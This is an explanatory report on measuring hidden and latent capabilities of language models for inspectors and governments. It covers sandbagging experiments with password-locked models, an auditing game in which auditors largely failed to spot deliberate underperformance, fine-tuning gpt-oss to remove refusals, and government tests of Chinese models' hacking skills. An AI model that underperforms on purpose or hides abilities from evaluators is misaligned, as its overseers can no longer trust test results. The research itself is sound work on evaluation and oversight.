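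Another reply concerned training length. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on many kinds of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that its base model never solved, however many attempts the base model had. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, during which the model wrote more than five million answers, so findings from short academic experiments may not apply to R1-Zero.

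Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, improved the answers of small base models without any training. On several benchmarks, the models did about as well in a single attempt as versions trained by reinforcement learning, and sometimes better. The method favours whole answers to which the base model assigns high probability. It raises the probability of each answer to a power, such as four, so that an answer twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Because listing every possible answer is impossible, the software repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and compares the model's probabilities to decide whether to keep each change. The method used several times as much inference compute but needed no answer key. For those models and tasks, the base weights must already have contained most of what the training appeared to add.

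*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, measured how much a model improves when a small number of its weights, chosen at random, are trained and the rest are frozen. Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to half the performance gap between the base model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands closed 95% of the gap.

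At two bytes each, 10,000 numbers occupy 20 kilobytes, roughly the size of ten pages of text. That is far too little to hold a new field of knowledge, so most of the ability must have come from the frozen weights. The paper suggests that this count could help distinguish elicitation from teaching, since a skill that takes many more numbers to produce is more likely to be new. But a small change can also make a model reason for longer, and it may then work out things it would never have written before. The 95% is also a share of what full fine-tuning achieved, and training on the scale of R1-Zero's might achieve much more.

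The evidence is strongest for the claim that short training runs on small models mostly bring out abilities the models already have. It is still unclear whether this also holds for the longest runs on the largest models. Part of the disagreement is only about whether a solution that a base model would find once in 10,000 attempts counts as an ability, and specifying how many attempts are allowed would settle that part.

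### Who needs to know the answer

An inspector verifying that a model stays below an agreed capability limit can largely ignore the dispute over whether further training creates an ability or uncovers it. If a rival can push the model over the limit with $200,000 and two weeks of training, the danger is the same either way. The inspector needs to know how much the training would cost and whether the rival has the staff, data and chips to do it.

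The dispute still affects how the inspector should test. If Yue and colleagues are right, the inspector can preview, with little compute, what reinforcement learning could make routine by running a base model several hundred times on each problem. The inspector would have to check the reasoning as well as the answers, for the reason Wen and colleagues give. If the training can add abilities that the base model never shows, the inspector will miss some of them in the preview and could find them only by training the model.

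Forecasts of what a stolen model might do in three years depend heavily on whether reinforcement learning adds ability. If it only brings out existing ability, gains from a fixed set of weights should shrink as trainers approach what the base model can do, and further progress will need a new base model. The value of the stolen file would then level off. If the training does add ability, the same file could keep improving for as long as its holder can supply harder tasks and more computing power, and a forecaster would have to watch the rival's spending on post-training as closely as its spending on new base models.

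### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models that anyone could fine-tune. Before the release, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an adversary could make the larger one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. OpenAI assumed an adversary with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

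Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software to further train a nearly finished version of the model. They first rewarded it for complying with requests it had learned to refuse, which cut refusals to nearly zero and hardly reduced its general abilities. They then trained one version on specialist biology questions, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles, with access to a command line and a browser.

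The biology version improved substantially, both because it no longer refused and because it was more capable. It still scored below o3, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, on all but one of OpenAI's main biology tests, and scored about the same as o3 on tests run with the outside organisation SecureBio. Training made little difference to hacking ability. The score on the hardest puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and no version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach the company's "High" risk level in either field.

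This is good evidence that the gap can be small, because the researchers had the developer's own methods and knew the model well. The result also supported a release that OpenAI wanted to make, so independent replication would be valuable. Wallace and colleagues say they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training sets were small, they did not restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data, and they used simple scaffolds.

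The scaffolds matter most for the hacking result. Wallace and colleagues found that the model usually failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too early. A better scaffold can sometimes fix such problems without any training. The researchers tried having the model choose among several possible actions at each step, which gained little, but they did not try dividing the work among several agents.

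### After heavy reinforcement learning

Wallace and colleagues had expected only limited gains in general ability because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. Similarly, the last stage of training for DeepSeek's R1 brought only marginal gains in mathematics and programming, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the reasoning training in earlier stages. The same stage greatly improved R1's results on tests of which answers people prefer, which the earlier stages had mostly neglected.

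Some AI safety researchers infer that the elicitation gap has shrunk, or at least stopped growing, since GPT-4. Developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning with checkable tasks, so a released model should already perform near its best on such tasks at the inference budget used in training. These researchers accept that the gap may be wider for messier tasks with no clear right answer. As a rough bound, they propose assuming that better elicitation could make the model as good at these messier tasks as it already is at comparable checkable ones.

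The bound depends on choosing a fair comparison. Coding agents, which get a lot of training because they earn developers a lot of money, make far fewer basic errors than agents that run a simulated shop or click through websites. Developers may have neglected shopkeeping and web browsing, in which case more training would close much of the difference. But those tasks may instead be harder for language models, and assuming equal ability would then overstate the danger, which a cautious government would prefer to understating it.

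Critics of the optimistic view argue that each generation of testers has failed to foresee the next improvement. Few people who tested GPT-4 in 2023 expected reinforcement learning to double a chat model's score in advanced mathematics within two years. A gap that is small with 2025 methods could widen again with those of 2028.

A service should therefore find out which version of the model it has. If its spies took a base model or an early snapshot, the rival's finished product may be far more capable, as R1 was compared with the V3 base. If they took a finished model that has had heavy reinforcement learning, tests of mathematics and programming are likely to be more accurate. Tests of negotiation or long-term planning would be much less certain, because it is difficult to train a model on such tasks without a reliable way to score the results.

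## Experiments with abilities hidden on purpose

The developers described so far wanted their models to do well, but an owner who expects an inspection may submit a model that performs below its real ability. AI researchers call this sandbagging, a term from competitive sports for deliberately playing badly to gain an advantage later. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares it to Volkswagen's concealment of its cars' high emissions.

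An owner can make a model sandbag by telling it to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers measured models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and then asked the models to hit chosen scores. The models that were best at reasoning and following instructions were the most susceptible. A service that holds the weights can rule out hidden instructions because it writes every prompt itself, whereas a subscriber can't see what instructions the owner adds. The service's main difficulty is underperformance that the owner has trained into the weights.

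### Locks with a known key

If inspectors fine-tune a suspect model on hacking puzzles and its score stays at 30%, either the model has no further ability or the training failed to bring it out. The score doesn't show which. Trying the same training on other models won't help unless inspectors already know what those models can do.

Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by hiding an ability themselves. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The password let the experimenters measure the full ability, so they could see how much of it an elicitation method recovered without the password. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, express the result as a fraction:

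recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score)

If a locked model scores 20% without the password and 70% with it, and fine-tuning raises the locked score to 60%, then fine-tuning has recovered 40 of the 50 hidden points, or 80%. Real inspectors could not calculate this because they would not have the score with the password.

### How few examples it took

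Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with about seven billion weights on four tasks: writing programs, solving mathematical problems, explaining faults in programs, and answering MMLU questions. They also trained much smaller models on an artificial task, applying a series of simple functions to four digits. Then they fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers to prompts that lacked the password.

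On the tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because its answers are single letters, so each example contains less information and is easier to memorise. Fine-tuning brought the models close to their full ability on three of the four main tasks. A large gap remained on the fourth, explaining faults, probably because the example explanations were hard for the models to imitate.

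Recovery also spread to abilities that the examples did not cover. Greenblatt and colleagues gave each subject its own password and trained the model on 512 examples from one subject. Performance on the other subjects usually recovered about as well as if the examples had covered them all, although the results varied more on MMLU. Recovery also spread between programming and mathematics. This partly answers Barnett and Thiergart's objection that evaluators test only for the abilities they think of, since inspectors who restored one hidden ability might restore others by accident.

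Inspectors should not count on this, however. The models locked with several passwords hid their abilities less completely from the start, and training on a subject that had never been locked did little to restore performance in the locked subjects. The inspectors' examples would have to come from within the hidden area.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that made many mistakes, the locked models outperformed it but often stayed far below their full ability, no matter how many examples they were given. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on examples from an earlier Claude model.

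Reinforcement learning, which needs no examples, recovered most of the ability to write programs and explain faults. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it produced hardly any right answers to reward.

All of these models had learned their skills before anyone locked them. In the artificial task, Greenblatt and colleagues also trained small models with the lock in place from the start, and these needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. The number of examples was still small, but nobody knows whether the same ratio would hold for a large language model.

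### Harder locks

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several elicitation methods, including prompts with worked examples, training a model not to refuse, and fine-tuning it on the task. Fine-tuning methods were generally the most effective, according to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026). Hofstätter and colleagues also strengthened some of the locks with circuit breaking, a kind of retraining that disrupts a model's normal internal activity. Steering largely failed on these harder locks. Steering pushes a model towards a certain behaviour by adjusting its internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights.

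Tan and colleagues later had more success without changing the weights. They compared a model's internal activity when it answered honestly with its activity when it was sandbagging, found the main direction in which the two differed, and reset the activity along it at a single layer. On simpler locks, this recovered the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. On circuit-broken models, it failed at every layer. A more elaborate method, which replayed the internal traces left by reading a password, restored the full ability even in circuit-broken models.

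These results come from three small models and multiple-choice science questions. The method that resets a single layer also needs recordings of the model answering honestly, which inspectors would struggle to get without knowing how to turn off the lock. Fine-tuning needs only some good answers and permission to train the model.

### Five models and one team of auditors

Inspectors would not know in advance whether a model was hiding anything. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well people can find out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Researchers from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. The other team, the auditors, had to work out which models were sandbagging.

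The auditors spent 160 person-hours examining the models without training them, then another 80 with training allowed. They estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. A verdict counted as correct if the estimate was at least 90% for an underperforming model or at most 50% for an honest one. The table shows their overall figures.

| Model | True status | Without training | With training |
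|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforming | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Underperforming | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Honest | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Yew | Honest | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly without training and two with it, both worse than the average result of tossing a coin. At the end of the first round, they suspected all three honest models and named Cedar, one of the other two, as the only model fit to deploy. The percentages they gave probably overstate their confidence, because the rules required extreme figures to win.

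Yet fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of a task restored full performance in both underperforming models. The auditors did this with Cedar during the game but ran out of time to try it on Oak's hidden ability to solve hacking puzzles. Taylor and colleagues showed only afterwards that it would have worked.

### Restoring an ability without knowing that anyone hid it

Training did not reliably show which models were hiding abilities, because honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab, an honest model, gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions. Most of the models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe after one example, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. An auditor who sees a score rise by 10 points can't easily tell whether training stopped a model from hiding its ability or just gave an honest model practice it lacked.

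Even when a model is hiding ability, the gain from a demonstration is a poor measure of how much. One demonstration raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by about 35 points, while the password raised it by 13, a recovery of about 270%. Most of the gain therefore can't have come from removing the lock, and inspectors who treated all 35 points as hidden ability would have overestimated what Oak was hiding by almost a factor of three.

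This may not matter to an intelligence service that only wants to know what a rival's model can do, because C(w,T,B) includes whatever training within the budget can achieve. Taylor and colleagues similarly recommend that developers routinely train a model on the kind of task in the test, rather than first trying to establish whether it is sandbagging.

Inspectors under an international agreement might need to know the difference, because accusing a state of cheating is much more serious than reporting a higher score than expected. They would also have trouble deciding when to stop training the model. Taylor and colleagues had the passwords, so they could confirm that training had restored everything. Inspectors who raised a model's score by 10 points would not know whether another 30 remained hidden.

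The game involved one team of auditors, and both underperforming models came from the same version of Llama, so it can't show how often auditors would fail in general. In an easier trial round with five simpler models, the auditors caught one of two underperforming models, were moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the honest ones. How well auditors do seems to depend heavily on how hard the other side tries.

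### What a state might do differently

A state would probably try harder to hide abilities than these researchers did. Greenblatt and colleagues say they did not model developers who deliberately hide abilities and might also use techniques to thwart fine-tuning. Taylor and colleagues think their models represent a malicious developer reasonably well, since people trained the underperformance in directly, but they warn that password locks may be easier to undo than other kinds of sandbagging. The models were also small. The largest had somewhat over 100 billion weights, less than a fifth as many as DeepSeek-V3.

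But unlike researchers, a state would want to keep using the model, and a lock can damage the ability it is supposed to hide. When Greenblatt and colleagues used a separate password for each subject, performance rose without a password and fell with one. A state might find it simpler to submit a weaker model and keep the good one elsewhere, and elicitation would not expose that.

The likelihood of a lock also depends on how a service obtained the weights. An owner who hands a model to inspectors knows they will test it. A developer whose weights were stolen probably trained the model for its own use and had little reason to lock its abilities, unless it wanted to make the weights less valuable to thieves. A low score is therefore more likely to have an ordinary cause, such as a poor scaffold, if the model was stolen than if it was submitted for inspection.

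In at least one real case, developers have trained models to withhold information they have learned. Chinese open-weight models often refuse questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or answer them falsely, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they must contain the information. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested elicitation methods on these models, which no researcher had specially prepared. They argue that artificial test models may be poor substitutes for such cases.

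They asked two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series 90 questions. Three methods most reliably produced more truthful answers: giving the model plain text to continue instead of a conversation, showing it examples of truthful answers on other subjects, and fine-tuning it to be honest in general. The best methods also worked on much larger models, including a version of DeepSeek-R1. None of these methods removed all the false answers.

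The success of such simple methods on models from a real developer is encouraging. But the censorship is probably meant to control what ordinary users read, not to defeat a foreign laboratory that has the weights. Casademunt and colleagues also knew the right answers to their questions, and chose ones that the models sometimes answered truthfully.

### Abilities beyond the inspectors' own

Most of the successes in these experiments relied on correct examples, which inspectors can write only for tasks that they, or a model they trust, can already do. They can supply one for a hacking puzzle with a published solution. But a government may worry most about abilities that its own specialists lack, and then nobody on the inspection team can write the examples. Greenblatt and colleagues identify this as the situation in which fine-tuning may be unreliable.

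If inspectors lack example solutions but can recognise success, as they often can in hacking, they can use reinforcement learning. This is less dependable than fine-tuning on examples. In experiments by Jang and colleagues, reinforcement learning failed to recover abilities from models built to resist it, while fine-tuning on example solutions recovered them quickly.

For open-ended research, inspectors may not be able to judge the answers either. They would then have to train the model on tasks they can judge and hope that its performance on the others improves too. In the auditing game, this kind of training restored much of Cedar's performance on other tasks but almost none of Oak's on the hacking puzzles.

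Some newer work is more encouraging. Ryd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned locked models on a weaker model's examples and then used reinforcement learning with the weaker model as the judge. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that this recovered almost all of the hidden ability, but adds that the locked models had not been built to resist elicitation. The paper's own test model, which withholds software flaws that its overseer would be unlikely to find, resisted elicitation much better than earlier ones, but more training overcame its resistance. Inspectors facing such a model would not know how much training was enough, because they could not find the missing flaws themselves.

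## Government tests of a rival's downloadable models

Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so American and British agencies can test a rival country's models without stealing them or negotiating an inspection. Unlike intelligence services, the agencies publish their methods and scores. In 2026 they assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, among others. These companies wanted their models to look good, so they are unlikely to have made them underperform on purpose. The remaining doubts are about which tasks the agencies chose and how hard they tried to get good results from the models.

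### Eight months behind, or two

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026, shortly after its release. CAISI (2026) ran the model on rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, using nine benchmarks in five domains. It concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, and so about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

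The table gives CAISI's scores as percentages. GPT-5.4 mini is a small, cheap American model that CAISI included mainly to compare costs.

| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 (estimated) | 46 | 71 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 81 | 73 |
| Software | PortBench (private) | 44 | 60 | 78 | 41 |
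| Science | FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 79 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 90 | 91 | 96 | 87 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46 | 63 | 79 | – |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 92 | 100 | 90 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 94 | 99 | 92 |

V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and one of the two science tests, and was one point behind on the other science test. Those five benchmarks alone would support DeepSeek's view. Nearly all of the disagreement comes from three other tests, on which V4 Pro was 14 to 17 points behind Opus: hacking puzzles, abstract reasoning, and PortBench, which requires rewriting command-line programs in a different programming language.

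### From many scores to one number

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θ<sub>i</sub>, each task j has a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and the probability that the model solves the task is a logistic function of the difference:

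p<sub>ij</sub> = σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73% if the model's ability is one unit higher and to 88% if it is two units higher. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some older ones. Because the method estimates each task's difficulty, it can compare models tested on different sets of benchmarks.

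CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28, GPT-5.4 mini 749, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1260. Opus 4.6's 199-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies the odds by about three. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

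A score of 800 only places a model relative to the others in the calculation, because adding 100 points to every model's ability and every task's difficulty would leave all the predictions the same. The score can't show whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing.

### What ± 28 covers

The ± 28 is a 95% confidence interval for V4 Pro's fitted ability. On a task that the model would solve half the time, it amounts to about four percentage points either way. The best American score rose by nearly 60 points a month between August 2025, when GPT-5 scored about the same as V4 Pro, and April 2026, when GPT-5.5 scored 1260. At that rate, 28 points is roughly half a month of progress.

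This margin applies only to the tasks, scaffold and budget that CAISI used. If a better scaffold doubled V4 Pro's odds of success on every task, the model's score would rise by 120 points, four times the stated margin. Its lag would shrink by about two months if the American models gained nothing from the same improvement, but they might well gain as much or more, in which case the lag would stay the same or grow.

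The method also gives each model a single ability score, although V4 Pro is plainly better at mathematics than at hacking. CAISI chose the single-score version because it is simple and predicts results well. Still, a government worried about hacking shouldn't rely on an average that includes olympiad problems. V4 Pro's 32% hacking score is also less certain than it looks, because CAISI ran only some of the 285 puzzles and used the fitted statistical model to estimate the score.

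### Choices that could have changed the answer

The choice of benchmarks probably mattered most. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have dropped the ones that favored V4 Pro after seeing the results. DeepSeek chose which results to publish in its own report. But committing in advance doesn't make a set of tests representative, and the overall result also depends on how much each test counts. CAISI gave the five domains equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test among the nine, counted for much more than any one of the mathematics tests. It was also the test on which V4 Pro trailed Opus by the most.

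Two of the benchmarks used tasks that DeepSeek could not have found on the web. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private. The ARC Prize Foundation also keeps the ARC-AGI-2 tasks private, although a few outside companies may have seen them. CAISI considers both benchmarks uncontaminated, so they are a useful check on the public ones.

For tasks that needed an agent, CAISI used the same simple ReAct scaffold for every model, with a budget of 1 million weighted tokens per task on PortBench and the hacking puzzles and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI says it fixed the scaffold and budget to keep the results comparable. If one model had a better scaffold or ten times the budget, nobody could tell how much of its lead came from the weights. That is a good reason when comparing countries, but it makes each score a lower bound on what the model can do. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench scores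 tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets.

CAISI also checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The match makes it unlikely that CAISI was running a damaged copy of the model or had chosen bad settings. It provides no evidence about the scaffold, because answering those questions doesn't require one.

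### GLM-5.2 and the developer's own prompt

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI finished testing it on 8 July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall capabilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking capabilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged by about six months overall and four in hacking. These figures are not strictly comparable with the eight-month lag found for V4 Pro, because CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 on abstract reasoning, the domain where V4 Pro had done worst against Opus.

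For the mathematics tests in its assessment, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had published with the weights. The prompt is only a request for an explanation, an exact answer and the model's confidence, but scores were 5–10% lower without it. With it, GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99% on the three tests, about level with the best American models. Someone who stole the weights but didn't have the prompt might have concluded that GLM-5.2 was well behind those models.

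In other respects, CAISI could elicit more of the American models' capabilities than a foreign tester could have. It had versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their external safeguards switched off, which reduced refusals. It did not remove the refusals trained into each model, and did not test versions of GLM-5.2 that others had altered to remove them. Those refusals probably did little to lower GLM-5.2's results in the exploit tests, since it never refused in a separate check on ten such tasks.

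### The British study

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers only hacking. Its first part used 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to some that take an expert. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, and V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

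The models were further behind on The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network. With up to 100 million tokens for each of ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an even earlier model that was not among the best at hacking when it came out. AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it treats these results as weaker evidence. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. Better scaffolds might help models keep track of the plan.

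AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The upper and lower figures for GLM-5.2 correspond to two neighbouring versions of Claude, released in November and February. Months are a fairly coarse measure of capability because a small difference in performance can shift a model's match from one American release to the next.

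AISI says that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" what the open-weight models can do, because it did not try to improve their performance with methods designed for them. "Slightly" is a judgement, since AISI did not measure how much such methods would have helped. AISI also repeated the short tasks with 50 million tokens per attempt and a larger set of 96 tasks, and each Chinese model still matched the same American ones. The lag was therefore unchanged with 20 times the token budget, although the scores themselves may have risen.

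### Where the agencies agree

The table sets the American and British results side by side. Some of the lags are simply the time between the two models' releases.

| Model | Tester | Tasks | Budget per attempt | Closest US model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | CAISI | Five domains | Up to 1M weighted tokens for agents | GPT-5 | About 8 |
| V4 Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 2.5M tokens | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
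| V4 Pro | AISI | Network attack | 100M tokens | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Four domains | Up to 1M weighted tokens for agents | GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | 1M weighted tokens or 300 messages | Opus 4.6 | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 2.5M tokens | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Network attack | 100M tokens | Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 |

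The agencies agree closely about GLM-5.2's hacking ability on short tasks, even though they used different tasks and budgets. They also agree that V4 Pro is weaker than Opus 4.6 at hacking. The eight-month and five-month figures for V4 Pro differ mostly because CAISI's figure also covers software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. Task length explains the rest of the spread better than budget does. AISI's results for GLM-5.2 differ by about three months between the short tasks and the network attack, and a larger budget did not change which models GLM-5.2 matched on the short tasks.

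A third tester, Irregular, came to a similar view. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* places the model in roughly the same range as GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but finds it less reliable. GLM-5.2 solved nothing in two sets of long tasks, although it often completed the early stages of an attack.

Neither agency compared scaffolds, so it is unclear how much a better one would have improved the models' results. The agencies' agreement is also less independent than it appears, because CAISI ran its agents in Inspect, a testing program that AISI developed. If Inspect's standard scaffold suits Chinese models badly, both agencies could underestimate them by a similar amount.

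Even one benchmark can give different results for the same weights. CAISI's July assessment scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9. Two weeks later, a joint evaluation by the two agencies scored it at 24.4, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Neither assessment explains the difference, which is larger than chance would usually produce. It is small compared with the scores of the best American models, but it would matter to inspectors if an agreed limit were 23.

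### Kimi K3, before its weights were public

The joint evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI mainly covered Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI made available on 16 July 2026, promising to release the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, before the agencies could download the weights. The agencies say the way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of hacking tests. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released the weights.

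Even with the file, a government agency would still have needed the hardware to run the model, though it can pay for that. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the file takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, lists a set-up with 64 or more specialised chips for serving it.

Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Across 41 tasks, its exploits never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine. The American models achieved it in about 20. If the flaws in these tasks were a random sample of similar flaws, Kimi K3's failures would rule out a success rate above about 7% with the same set-up.

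Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from that single success that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it initial access. The average alone would have suggested that the model gets stuck halfway. How often it would succeed is much less clear, since one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

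CAISI based its estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, so the estimate has a wide margin of error. Of the four 2026 estimates, it is the weakest measure of general hacking ability, and the agencies label the whole assessment preliminary.

### Disputes over budgets and lags

One outside security researcher has argued that the agencies' tests fail to bring out the full capabilities of unusual models. According to the researcher, Kimi K3 uses so many tokens that it probably ran out of them while it was still improving, and GLM-5.2 gets worse quickly as its input grows longer, which a suitable scaffold could prevent. The researcher also objected that the 100-million-token limit allows less work than it seems to. An agent's scaffold resends the whole task history to the model at every step, and the limit counts all of that repeated text.

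AISI's cost figures support this last point. At the prices CAISI listed in May, 100 million tokens of new input for V4 Pro would cost $174, but AISI puts the cost of a full 100-million-token attempt at about $1.19. The cost could be that low only if nearly all the tokens were repeated text, for which DeepSeek charged less than a hundredth of the normal price.

CAISI's weighted tokens largely avoid the problem. An output token counts in full, each new input token counts as 0.23, and every input token, new or repeated, adds another 0.02. Suppose that an attempt at the network attack uses 100 million tokens, of which 1 million are output, 2 million are new input and 97 million are repeated. In weighted tokens, this comes to

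1 million + 0.23 × 2 million + 0.02 × 99 million = 3.44 million.

A limit of 100 million tokens is then only about three and a half times CAISI's limit of 1 million, not a hundred times. Anyone comparing two agencies' budgets has to convert them to a common measure first, and the conversion depends on how long the attempts ran.

The complaint about budgets applies more strongly to Kimi K3 than to GLM-5.2. AISI reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so more tokens used the same way would probably have achieved little, though a different scaffold might still have helped it past that step. The 50-million-token check, which partly addresses the complaint, covered only the short tasks.

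Others have disputed how far behind the Chinese models are. An April 2026 White House memorandum claimed that models trained by copying the outputs of American ones (distillation) only appear to perform comparably on selected benchmarks. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, and gave GLM 5.1's hacking ability as a counterexample.

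Dual Use's *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*, from the same website, tested V4 Pro and GLM 5.1 on ten simulated break-ins. The two models tended to find different flaws, and their combined results matched those of Opus 4.7. The sample was small, and the combination had twice the budget of either model alone. Still, the agencies could miss this effect because they test each model by itself, and an attacker can download both.

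Broader indexes also give shorter lags than CAISI's. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated 4.4 months from METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete. These are averages over several releases and different benchmarks, so they don't contradict a figure of eight months for V4 Pro. They do show that competent testers' estimates of how far China is behind could differ by a factor of two.

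### Two errors in opposite directions

Memorised answers raise a model's score and light elicitation lowers it, so the two errors can cancel out. For example, a model that would solve 50% of new tasks with good elicitation might gain ten points from memorised answers and lose ten to a weak scaffold. Its score of 50% would then be accurate only by coincidence.

Private tasks address contamination, and better scaffolds and bigger budgets address light elicitation, but neither approach fixes the other problem. To find out which error is affecting the results, a tester has to change one thing at a time, running new tasks with the same scaffold and the same tasks with a better scaffold.

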